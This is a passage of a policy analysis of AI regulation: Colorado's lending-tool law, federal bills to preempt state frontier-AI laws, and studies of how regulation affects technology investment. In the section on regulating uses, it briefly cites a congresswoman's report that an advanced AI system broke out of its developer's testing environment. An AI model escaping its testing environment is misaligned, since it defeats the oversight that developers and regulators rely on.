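This law would help the rejected applicant, though less than the 2024 version would have. The 2024 version required the developer and the bank to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new law relies heavily on applicants noticing a problem, and a single applicant cannot see that a tool rejects one ethnic group more often than another.

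The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the dispute over its meaning now centers on the attorney general's rules. In Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, and complains that the state has not published an estimate of their cost. It objects most forcefully to a presumption in the October draft. If a loan officer reviewed a tool's score and then made a decision consistent with it, the bank would have to show that the tool had not influenced the decision.

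The Chamber is right that a careful officer and an accurate tool will often agree. But without such a presumption, a bank could always say that its officers had decided for themselves, and an applicant could not prove otherwise. The lawsuit adds to the uncertainty, since the court's order also covers the replacement law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still on hold in October.

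### What did businesses object to?

The table compares the laws, with Colorado's two versions on separate rows.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Main business complaint | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Labelling, human oversight, safety duties for frontier models | About $20,400 | Vague wording and late guidance | In force, with fines on hold until at least January 2027 |
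| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Cooperation with government policy | None | Few complaints | In force |
| Canada's AIDA | Assessing and reducing harm and bias | C$25m or 5% of worldwide revenue | Content left to later regulations | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notices, appeals | $20,000 per violation | Heavy duties and unclear definitions | Repealed before it took effect |
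| Colorado's 2026 law | Documentation, notices, correction, human review | $20,000 per violation | Detailed rules and little time to prepare | Due in January 2027, with a lawsuit pending |

Breadth alone does not seem to be the problem. Japan's law covers the most subjects but requires the least, so businesses had little to oppose. Colorado is a better test because its legislature voted on both a demanding version and a lighter one. The 2024 law passed the two chambers by a combined 69 votes to 29. Its replacement passed by 91 to 7, even though it still covers jobs, lending, insurance, education and health care, and Morrison Foerster (2026) describes it as broadly applicable. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) reports that large technology companies and the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch both stood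 behind Polis at the signing.

The comparison is imperfect. The replacement is somewhat narrower as well as lighter, because it excludes many routine tools, such as ordinary spreadsheets and spell-checkers. Legislators also had to consider a court case and a June deadline, and an opponent of the 2024 law could vote for the new one just to get rid of the old one.

Breadth does matter indirectly, because it determines how many organisations a duty burdens. Even school districts complained about Colorado's first law. SB 1047 was also demanding, but no school district would have had to comply with it.

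Complaints about unclear wording came up in South Korea, Canada and Colorado, under maximum fines that ranged from $20,400 to 5% of worldwide revenue. Reason Foundation's *Colorado's attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won't protect consumers*, for example, pointed out that a program that only filtered out incomplete job applications might count as high-risk under the 2024 law. Companies may also complain about vagueness to avoid admitting that they dislike the duty itself. In South Korea, the complaint is easy to believe because the fines are so small and the guidelines came so late. In Colorado, the industry rejected a compromise and accepted a deal only after the legislature had removed the most demanding duties, which suggests that it objected more to the burden of those duties than to unclear wording.

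### Is there any usable investment data?

Stanford's AI Index gives comparable figures for Canada, Japan and South Korea, but only for years before the Japanese and South Korean laws took effect. From 2023 to 2024, private AI investment rose from $1.6 billion to $2.9 billion in Canada, where AIDA, with its large fines and undefined duties, was still before Parliament. It rose from $0.7 billion to $0.9 billion in Japan and fell from $1.4 billion to $1.3 billion in South Korea. Canada's increase is the opposite of what one would expect if pending laws deterred investors, but the figures are too small to support a conclusion either way. The Toronto developer Cohere alone raised $500 million in July 2024, more than a third of Canada's increase.

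Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, forecast that Colorado's 2024 law could leave the state with 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion less economic output in 2030 through its effects on developers. The institute started with a much smaller estimate, based on venture capital. It expected Colorado's economy to grow by $28 billion in 2026 and assumed $10,426 of venture capital for every million dollars of growth, or $292 million in total. It then applied a 17% fall in venture deals, taken from a study of the EU's data-protection law, which gave a loss of about $50 million that year. This method produced a loss of 328 jobs by 2030, or 764 with a larger figure from the same study, a 39.6% fall in the amount raised per deal.

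The institute reached 30,359 by applying roughly the same 40% to the whole technology sector's contribution to growth, which made the loss 40 times as large. Nothing in the study justifies that step. The study measured the money that young companies raised from investors, but most of a technology sector's output comes from established companies selling to customers. A separate forecast of 40,000 lost jobs among users of AI rests on a 1% rise in production costs across six industries, which the institute assumed as an illustration. Neither forecast includes any benefit to people whom the law would have protected from discrimination.

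Figures on companies leaving Colorado are also weak evidence about AI law. A study for the Colorado Chamber of Commerce counted 98 major employers that had moved or expanded out of the state since 2019 and attributed the moves to the state's regulations. But the count starts five years before SB 24-205 passed, and the study covers regulation of every kind. By the institute's own account, Colorado ranked fifth among American states for venture capital in 2024, although the law passed in the first half of that year.

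The 2024 law never took effect, so a study could measure only how investors reacted to the prospect of it. Its replacement may eventually offer a better test, but researchers will have trouble choosing a "before" period because Colorado's companies have been expecting an AI law since May 2024.

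## Why do opponents of state laws want one federal standard?

Many critics of SB 53 and the RAISE Act say they can accept rules for frontier developers, but not from 50 separate legislatures. They want Congress to set one standard and override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. Scott Peters, one of six members of Congress who introduced a federal bill in July 2026, said it would replace "a fifty-state patchwork" with uniform rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

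### How light laws could add up

Rinehart's highest estimate for complying with New York's bill was $562,000 in the first year. If all 50 states passed laws that each required as much separate work, the total would be $28 million. That is 5.6% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.06% for one with $50 billion. But if 49 states copied the first state's law and each copy added only a tenth as much work, the total would be $3.3 million. So the cost depends much more on how much the laws differ than on how many there are.

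Fifty legislatures also give investors 50 places to watch for a harsher law. If each had an independent 2% chance of passing one in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

That overstates the danger, because a developer could stop selling in a small state, as it could in a small country. Only a few states are too large to give up. If there are four such states, the chance falls to about 8%, close to the one-in-twelve chance at which the firm in the earlier investment example started to wait.

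The best argument for one federal standard is that a state's law can affect people who have no vote in that state. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so if California required a change to the training, Texans would get the changed model too. This objection holds even if the change costs very little.

### How different are the frontier laws?

So far, the states' frontier AI laws hardly differ. The laws in California, New York and Illinois all center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a free-market think tank. The report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the three laws' transparency provisions as substantially identical.

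Where the laws differ, a company can usually follow the strictest. A developer that reports safety incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, will also meet California's usual, longer deadline. Illinois also requires an outside audit, and one audit could satisfy any state that later copied the rule. This approach would fail if one state required something that another prohibited, or if each required its own approved auditor, but the three laws contain no obvious conflict like this.

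The patchwork of state laws is a more serious problem for the loan-scoring start-up. Colorado has its own rules for automated decisions about lending, California has others under its privacy law, and a 20-person company does not have billions in sales over which to spread the legal costs. However, a federal law about frontier models would leave most of those rules in place.

### Six federal attempts

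The table lists the main attempts to set or clear the way for a national standard.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Main duties | Effect on state law | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, removed July 2025 | State governments | None for companies | Up to ten years without most state AI laws | State officials, child-safety advocates |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal agencies | None for companies | Lawsuits and pressure through federal grants | Governors of both parties |
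| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with most duties above $500 million | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | Three-year ban on laws that specifically regulate model development | House Democrats, unions, consumer and safety groups |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Permanent preemption on three subjects | Americans for Responsible Innovation, unless amended |
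| Senate draft, September 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care; government can block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Safety and consumer groups want states to keep their powers |
| SAFE AI Act, outline of November 2026 | Frontier developers | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, emergency orders | States can go further | Conflicts with the demand for one standard |

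In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than any of these with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development.

### Removing state laws without replacing them

The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how it shrank from ten years to a proposed five before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. The moratorium contained no federal safety duties, so if it had passed, developers would not have been legally required to publish a safety framework anywhere in the United States, and rejected borrowers in Colorado would have lost the protections in that state's law.

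On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried another way to limit state AI laws by signing an executive order. The order could not repeal those laws, so it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also directed officials to identify burdensome state laws, withhold some broadband grants from states that had them, and draft a preemption bill for Congress.

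The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado four months later. For investors, a lawsuit is less useful than a federal law, which could have settled which rules would survive. While the case went on, companies still had to decide whether to prepare for rules that might never apply.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. It covered much more than frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft included text from several earlier bills on subjects such as AI education and fraud. Its frontier rules closely followed those of the three states, with two large additions. Licensed outside organisations would assess the biggest developers every six months, and fines could reach $1 million for each day of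 a violation.

In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people used AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to displace the three frontier laws, a California law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

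Bullock thinks the effect would have been much wider, because courts tend to look at what a law does as well as what it claims to regulate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, while federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state rule about what chatbots may tell children could count as regulating development if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock also expected the draft to displace Colorado's replacement law.

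House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)). Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum rules into a federal maximum.

The three-year limit was a compromise that left investors uncertain. A developer planning a laboratory in 2026 would have known that state rules could return in about 2029, but not what they would be. Bullock was concerned instead that Congress, which finds it harder to legislate than states do, might leave the 2026 rules unchanged for those three years, when states might otherwise have passed stronger laws as models became more dangerous.

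Even so, Bullock thought the draft's frontier rules were better than the states'. Under Illinois's law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who can compete by being lenient. The federal draft would have let officials license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. Bullock also argues that a serious national security threat would need a federal response, and that the government cannot build the expertise for one in a few days. That is a better reason for a federal law than the cost of following three similar state laws, and it doesn't require Congress to override state laws on other subjects.

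### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases the model and report safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. A "large" developer also needs a safety framework and an annual audit. To count as large, it must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. If a developer exceeds $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed organisation must also judge at least every six months whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

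The FRONTIER Act would permanently stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reports. States would keep their laws on privacy, consumer protection and children's safety. That exemption persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to support the bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*). ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the preemption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers.

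The bill's preemption covers only the issues that the federal rules address, as Trahan's office says, but it covers more companies than those rules do. The federal duties apply to models above 10^26 operations, while the ban on state rules protects the developer of any AI model. Kaplan of Anthropic says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less computation than that. Anthropic would owe no federal release report for those models, and California could not demand one either. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the gap would grow as training became more efficient.

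The timing also leaves a gap, because large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks but the preemption would take effect immediately. If it covers existing laws, California would have to stop enforcing its framework rules up to a year before the federal ones began. The word "new" makes this uncertain, because a court might decide that SB 53, already in force, is not a new obligation. Congress could fix both problems by letting state rules continue until equivalent federal duties applied to the same companies.

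The bill also gives investors less protection from strict state laws than they might expect. It would preempt mild state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, which cost companies little. But it does not clearly prevent a state from passing the laws that investors fear most, such as a ban on risky releases like the one in SB 1047 or a limit on computing for frontier research like the one in California's SB 27.

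### Who can stop a model?

The bill's greatest benefit to investors may have little to do with state law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, under powers Congress had not designed for AI and without due process. A developer could therefore lose a main product even though there was no federal statute on frontier AI.

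The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. No other official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process.

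These orders could still be expensive. A company whose model earns $100 million a month would lose about $150 million if the model were off the market for 45 days. Unless it raised a constitutional claim, the company could not ask a court to review a provisional order until a final one followed. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. But the June episode shows that the government can stop a model even without such orders. An investor may reasonably prefer a strict power with a deadline and a hearing to one that officials improvise.

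### The Senate draft and the November proposals

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stricter bill in September. The draft would override state AI laws. The senators were considering a duty of care, which would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

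This draft shows why replacing many laws with one doesn't necessarily make investment more attractive. At Rinehart's highest estimate, complying with three separate state laws would cost a developer $1.7 million in the first year. A developer whose model earned $100 million a month would lose $300 million if the government blocked it for three months. A duty of care also creates the uncertainty that companies complained about in SB 1047.

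On 16 September a coalition of safety and consumer groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups ask for mandatory standards that the government sets, independent audits and a federal minimum that states can exceed.

By November, Representative Trahan had proposed revisions that would keep stronger state laws. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, a Utah Republican, also wanted to leave room for state safeguards, so support for them is not limited to Democrats.

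A federal minimum fills the gap that preemption can leave, but it does not give companies a single set of rules, because they would also have to watch for stricter state laws. It might still reduce the differences between states, because a legislature that considers the federal rules adequate has less reason to write its own.

None of these bills is likely to settle the matter quickly. Any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after control of Congress changes. Democrats will have more say over which bills advance, which makes broad preemption less likely. Investors could then wait another year or more to learn whether state laws will last.

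### Should the law regulate only uses?

Andreessen Horowitz and some other investors argue that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone. Regulators can pursue a bank under lending law if it discriminates with a loan-scoring tool, and prosecutors can charge a criminal who uses a chatbot to commit fraud. A start-up could then build a model without first working out every harm others might do with it.

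Punishing people who misuse AI works reasonably well when the victim can identify the culprit and the culprit can pay. It works badly for a biological attack, because punishing the attacker does not help the people killed, and the attacker may be abroad or have no money. Sometimes there is no user to punish. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had that week broken out of its own developer's testing environment. A law about customers' use of AI would not have required the developer to prevent this or report it.

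Regulating uses of AI is also not necessarily cheaper for the companies that venture capital firms fund. Colorado's 2024 law regulated uses such as hiring and lending, and businesses fought it for two years. Unlike a rule about frontier training, a rule about lending binds banks and often 20-person start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz's approach would keep costs low only if governments relied mostly on existing law. If each state wrote new rules for each use, small companies would face a much worse patchwork than the one frontier developers face now.

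### Money and motives

Both sides have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a national framework, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target in the 2026 congressional elections. On the other side, Carson helped found Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to one of the network's groups in February 2026. ARI also ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

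At Rinehart's highest estimate, $100 million would pay for about 178 companies to comply with New York's law for a year, far more than the law covers. So the donors must be worried about something other than the paperwork under today's frontier laws, such as stricter future laws or rules for other kinds of AI. Anthropic has its own interest in these laws, since it already publishes much of what they require and a rival that doesn't would have to catch up.

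Elections are a poor test of who is right about preemption, because voters choose candidates for many reasons and political committees advertise on whatever subject they think will move voters. Despite the election spending, Congress had passed no preemption law by early December 2026, and the newest House proposals left more power with the states.

Donors with a financial interest can still be right about costs. One way to separate the argument from the motive is to ask whether a company would accept a single federal law as strict as the strictest state's. A company that objected only to inconsistency should welcome that law, because it would end the differences between states. A company that objects to the duties themselves would be better off with three light state laws than with the Senate's duty of care.

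## What do studies find about regulation and technology investment?

Interest rates, new technology and a few enormous deals all affect investment totals, so comparing the totals from before and after a law cannot show what the law did. Economists try to isolate a law's effect by comparing the places or companies it covers with similar ones it doesn't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a law aimed only at frontier developers, so the evidence comes from laws on privacy, employment and AI in general. Some of that evidence is much more relevant to frontier-only laws than the rest.

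### How difference-in-differences works

The usual method is difference-in-differences. A researcher measures the change in a group that the law covers and the change in a similar group outside it over the same period, and treats the gap between the two as the law's effect. Suppose that a privacy law takes effect in Europe, and that the monthly number of venture deals changes like this:

| Start-ups | Before | After | Change |
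|---|---|---|---|
| European, data-heavy | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| American, data-heavy | 200 | 260 | +30% |
| European, other industries | 100 | 114 | +14% |
| American, other industries | 200 | 240 | +20% |

A study can report a "fall" in investment in years when investment was growing, because the fall is relative to what would otherwise have happened. Deals for Europe's data-heavy start-ups rose to 110, but if Europe would otherwise have kept pace with the United States, it would have had 130, so deals fell 15% in relative terms. A simple before-and-after comparison would show only the rise.

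Everything depends on that "if". Researchers usually check that the two groups moved together before the law, which makes it more believable that they would have gone on doing so. The check cannot rule out some other shock that hit Europe at the same time. A triple-difference design removes some of these shocks by also comparing industries that the law hardly affects. In the example, Europe's other industries fell 5% behind their American counterparts, which a privacy law is unlikely to explain. Taking that out leaves a relative fall of about 11%:

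(1.10 / 1.30) ÷ (1.14 / 1.20) ≈ 0.89

The simple comparison exaggerates the damage if the law diverts deals from Europe to America, because it counts each diverted deal as both a European loss and an American gain. If investors would have made ten of the new American data-heavy deals in Europe without the law, the American total would have been 250 without it, a rise of 25%. Europe's expected total would then be 125, and its loss 12% instead of 15%.

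### American venture capital after the GDPR

The best-known studies of this kind are about the GDPR, which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) came out six months after enforcement began. The same researchers later extended the data to the end of 2019 and summarised the results in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (2021). The number of deals European start-ups closed each month fell by 26.1% relative to American start-ups. The fall was similarly large relative to countries such as Canada, Israel and Japan, so an American boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

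Deals with EU start-ups fell most among investors from outside Europe, by 22.2%, compared with 12.1% among investors from the start-up's own country. Jia and colleagues suggest that local investors know more about how strictly their own regulator will enforce the law, and may also have fewer good alternatives.

The group's paper on transatlantic investment exists in two versions with different headline figures.

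| | June 2025 version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Difference-in-differences between EU and US start-ups | Triple difference, which also compares industries more and less exposed to data rules |
| What it counts | Deals with an American lead investor | Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones |
| Relative fall | 20.6% in deals, 13.2% in money | 19.2% in rounds, in exposed European industries |

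NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the June version. It rounds the falls to 21% and 13% and puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year.

That last figure is less reliable than the others. Jin and colleagues calculated it by applying a 10% fall to the average amount invested in deals with American participation, about $55 million a month for each EU country, across 24 countries and 12 months. The 10% estimate meets only the weakest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, and about a third of the deals in the sample had no recorded amount.

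The revision addresses a weakness in the June version, which found that American-led deals fell by about 25% for European start-ups that relied on data but also by about 15% for those that didn't. The GDPR may have caused some of the second fall, because it applies to nearly every company that holds personal data. But anything else that made Europe less attractive to investors in 2018 could also have caused it, and the triple difference removes any change common to both kinds of start-up.

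The 19.2% fall therefore leaves out rounds in which Americans invested alongside Europeans, so it doesn't measure all American investment in Europe. The June version found that these joint rounds became more common, but it gives the increase as 37 percent in one place and 37 percentage points in another, so the size of the increase is unclear. Joint rounds averaged about 36% of European deals, so a 37 percent increase would add about 13 points to their share, while 37 percentage points would roughly double it.

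American investors did not measurably pull back when the EU adopted the GDPR, although companies then faced two years of doubt about what it would mean in practice. They pulled back when enforcement began, by up to 26% in the first ten months and by about 15% at the end of 2019. The drop looks more like a response to actual compliance than to the prospect of a law, which matters for the argument about AI bills. Jin and colleagues note, however, that uncertainty also rose in 2018, because the large platforms on which many start-ups depend waited until around the start date to announce how they would comply.

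Two of the June version's authors, Liad Wagman and Jian Jia, acknowledged support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology-policy group. Tests found no difference in trends before the law, and I see no sign of bias in the results.

Little of this evidence applies to a law like SB 53. Half of the European deals in the June sample were worth less than $1 million, and a frontier law mostly doesn't cover companies that small. Investors also pulled back more from start-ups that relied on data than from others, because the GDPR, unlike SB 53, regulates data. The GDPR also allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, far above California's cap. Foreign investors' extra caution could matter more for Britain, which the sample counts as part of the EU, because most of the funds that back frontier laboratories are based outside Britain. Jia and colleagues warn against applying their results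 to other places and laws.

### Start-ups and medical devices under the AI Act

The most worrying figures on the AI Act come from a student thesis that used Crunchbase records of more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023. After the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the number of new AI start-ups fell in the EU relative to the United States. The result held when the analysis included the rest of the world and accounted for the GDPR.

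The proposal's effect is hard to separate from that of other events in those years. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal and set off a rush to found AI companies. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that industries more exposed to generative AI then saw 20% more start-ups formed than less exposed ones. If American founders responded faster, the gap with Europe would have widened even without a law. Bena and colleagues also found new companies appearing well outside the established technology hubs, which weakens that explanation a little. The Crunchbase data may also distort the comparison, because companies tend to be added after they raise money. The newest start-ups are therefore missing, and more of them will be missing in Europe if founders there take longer to find a backer.

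Research on health care has found less evidence that regulation reduces investment. In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) examined approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement, except in OECD data. Those data showed a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries, which may not be due to the Act, because Europe attracted less AI investment than the United States long before it.

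Both results could be right. A founder can drop an idea within a week of reading about a new law, but a medical device that reached the market in 2022 had usually been in development for years. Medical-device makers were also used to heavy regulation. A study of approvals could therefore easily miss an effect on founders. A count of new companies, meanwhile, doesn't show whether the companies that were never started would have made anything useful.

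Neither result provides much evidence about frontier rules, because legislators added them only after the 2021 proposal. If the proposal did discourage founders, the high-risk rules are the most likely cause. That would count against a comprehensive law but hardly against a narrow bill.

### Research spending across whole economies

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) tried to explain why the EU spends a smaller share of GDP on research and development than the United States (2.2% against 3.6% in 2021 to 2023). Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they attributed 1.7% of the gap to the strictness of regulation. They attributed between 34% and 51% of the gap to each of three other factors: fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending.

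The estimate is small and has a wide margin of error, from −4.0% to 9.7%. At the upper end, regulation would account for about 0.14% of the EU's economic output, or more than €20 billion a year. That is a large amount of research spending, though still a small part of the gap.

A bigger problem is the measure of regulation, an OECD index of product-market rules, such as licensing requirements and state control of businesses, that barely reflects laws on data or AI. Public research spending is also part of the total being explained, so some of its contribution follows automatically from how the total is calculated. And if regulation helped to keep Europe's technology industry small, that effect would be counted under the mix of industries. The six shares add up to about 155%, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors. The paper is good evidence against blaming general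 business regulation for most of Europe's lag, but it can't be used to estimate how an AI law would affect investment.

Tomić and Dragičević's patent figures are more specific but cover too little time. Applications for AI patents in 2021 alone were 98% above the 2016 to 2020 average in the EU and 79% above it in the United States. Many of the inventions must have predated the Commission's proposal, and no company had to obey the Act for years afterwards. The EU was also spending heavily on chips and digital research, and Tomić and Dragičević accept that they cannot separate the effect of that spending from that of regulation.

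For the GDPR, they found that patents in privacy technology grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. Patents with applicants or inventors in several countries, a rough sign of quality, grew faster in the EU, by 71% against 44% in the United States. However, a privacy law creates demand for privacy technology, so these patents are a poor guide to the GDPR's effect on other companies.

### Companies that stay small

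Research on size thresholds is closer to the design of a narrow bill. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, studies French companies, which become subject to many labour rules when they reach 50 employees. If those rules discourage growth, companies just below 50 employees have less reason to invent something that would make them expand.

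The economists found that the share of companies filing patents dropped sharply just below the 50-employee threshold, and that companies there responded less to a rise in demand for their products. Using an economic model, they estimated a loss of about 5% of innovation across the economy. The loss was mostly in small improvements to existing products, perhaps because a company that expects a breakthrough will grow far past the threshold regardless of the rules.

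That last finding is consistent with the earlier argument that a fast-growing developer would not stay below a threshold to avoid inexpensive duties. The French rules are also more burdensome than SB 53's, because they impose lasting costs on fairly small companies.

The method would be hard to copy. Aghion and colleagues had records of many French companies, enough to see an unusual pattern at one exact company size. But only a few developers are near California's thresholds. If one of them kept a training run just below 10^26 operations, researchers would need its internal emails to find out why.

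### Asking start-ups and investors

Surveys let researchers ask about motives directly, but the organisation running the survey often has a stake in the answer. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, ran one of the best-known surveys, the *AI Act Impact Survey*, in 2022 with similar bodies in other European countries, including Hub France IA. It covered 113 start-ups and a few venture funds. About 16% of the start-ups said they were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. A project manager at Hub France IA warned that the resulting slowdown "could destroy the AI ecosystem in the EU".

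The 16% of start-ups that were considering a move amount to 18 of the 113 surveyed, and considering a move is much easier than making one. The organisers also shared the data with members of the European Parliament while the Act was still under negotiation, according to ActuIA, a French news site about AI. Start-ups that wanted a lighter law therefore had a reason to sound alarmed. ActuIA adds that only 65% of the start-ups had been familiar with the law before the survey, so about a third were predicting their response to a law they hadn't been familiar with.

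Surveys are more useful when they ask what companies have already done. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. The main reasons were data handling and safety checks, so the GDPR may be as responsible as the AI Act. Removing a feature can reduce sales, but it does not show that a company lost an investor.

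As far as the samples suggest, none of these respondents trains frontier models, so their answers are evidence about the loan-scoring start-up's problems under a comprehensive law. The evidence about the largest laboratories comes from their behaviour. Most signed the EU's code of practice and continued selling in Europe.

### A few enormous deals

A few very large deals can dominate AI investment totals, which makes a law's effect on other start-ups hard to see. In February 2026, three companies received $156 billion of the $189 billion in venture investment worldwide, according to Crunchbase figures reported by HumanXAI (2026). If a law had cut what every other start-up raised by a fifth, the monthly total would have been only about 3.5% lower.

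European totals have the same problem on a smaller scale. HumanXAI's *Europe's $17.6B quarter reveals a continent betting on physical AI* (2026) reports that venture funding there rose by 30% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to $17.6 billion, while the number of deals fell by 40%, so the average deal more than doubled in size. A supporter of the AI Act could accurately quote the rise in funding, and an opponent could accurately quote the fall in deals.

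The way a database assigns deals to countries can also affect what a study finds. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) examined OECD figures in which IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025. Most of that infrastructure money came from a single entry for one country's investors, and among EU members alone the share was 28%. The table sorted the money by the investor's country, so it could not show which country's start-ups received it. The paper also found that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide.

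Shares of a total can mislead too. When OpenAI raises $110 billion, Europe's share of world investment can fall even if European start-ups raise more than usual. Counting deals avoids this problem, which is one reason to trust the GDPR studies' deal counts more than their dollar amounts. But a count treats a $500,000 round and a $110 billion round as equal, and frontier laws mostly concern companies that raise very large rounds. Researchers could publish totals with and without the ten largest deals, and separately count the companies that raise more than, say, $100 million, but few of the figures politicians quote are presented this way.

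### Share prices, and the missing direct test

Event studies offer a quicker test by measuring how companies' share prices move in the days around a piece of news, after adjusting for the market as a whole. If investors expect a law to reduce profits, the shares should fall at once. No event study appears to exist for SB 1047, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, and no other published research seems to have measured their effect on investment.

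The effect of SB 1047 is hard to measure from share prices, partly because the most relevant companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private when Newsom vetoed the bill. Alphabet was publicly traded, but it was worth about $2 trillion. Compliance costs of $20 million would be 0.001% of that, and even a delay that cost $500 million would be 0.025%. Shares in large technology companies routinely move by 1% in a day, so an effect of that size would be too small to detect.

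More data would not solve the problem while there are so few developers. Bertamini and colleagues show that the smallest effect a study can detect depends on how many independent cases drive its result, however many observations it has. Their own test, on AI hiring and employment in 24 to 27 European countries, drew most of its signal from two or three countries. It could reliably detect only effects at least 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the one it found. A study of half a dozen frontier laboratories would face the same limit, so a finding of "no effect" would be very weak evidence that there was none.

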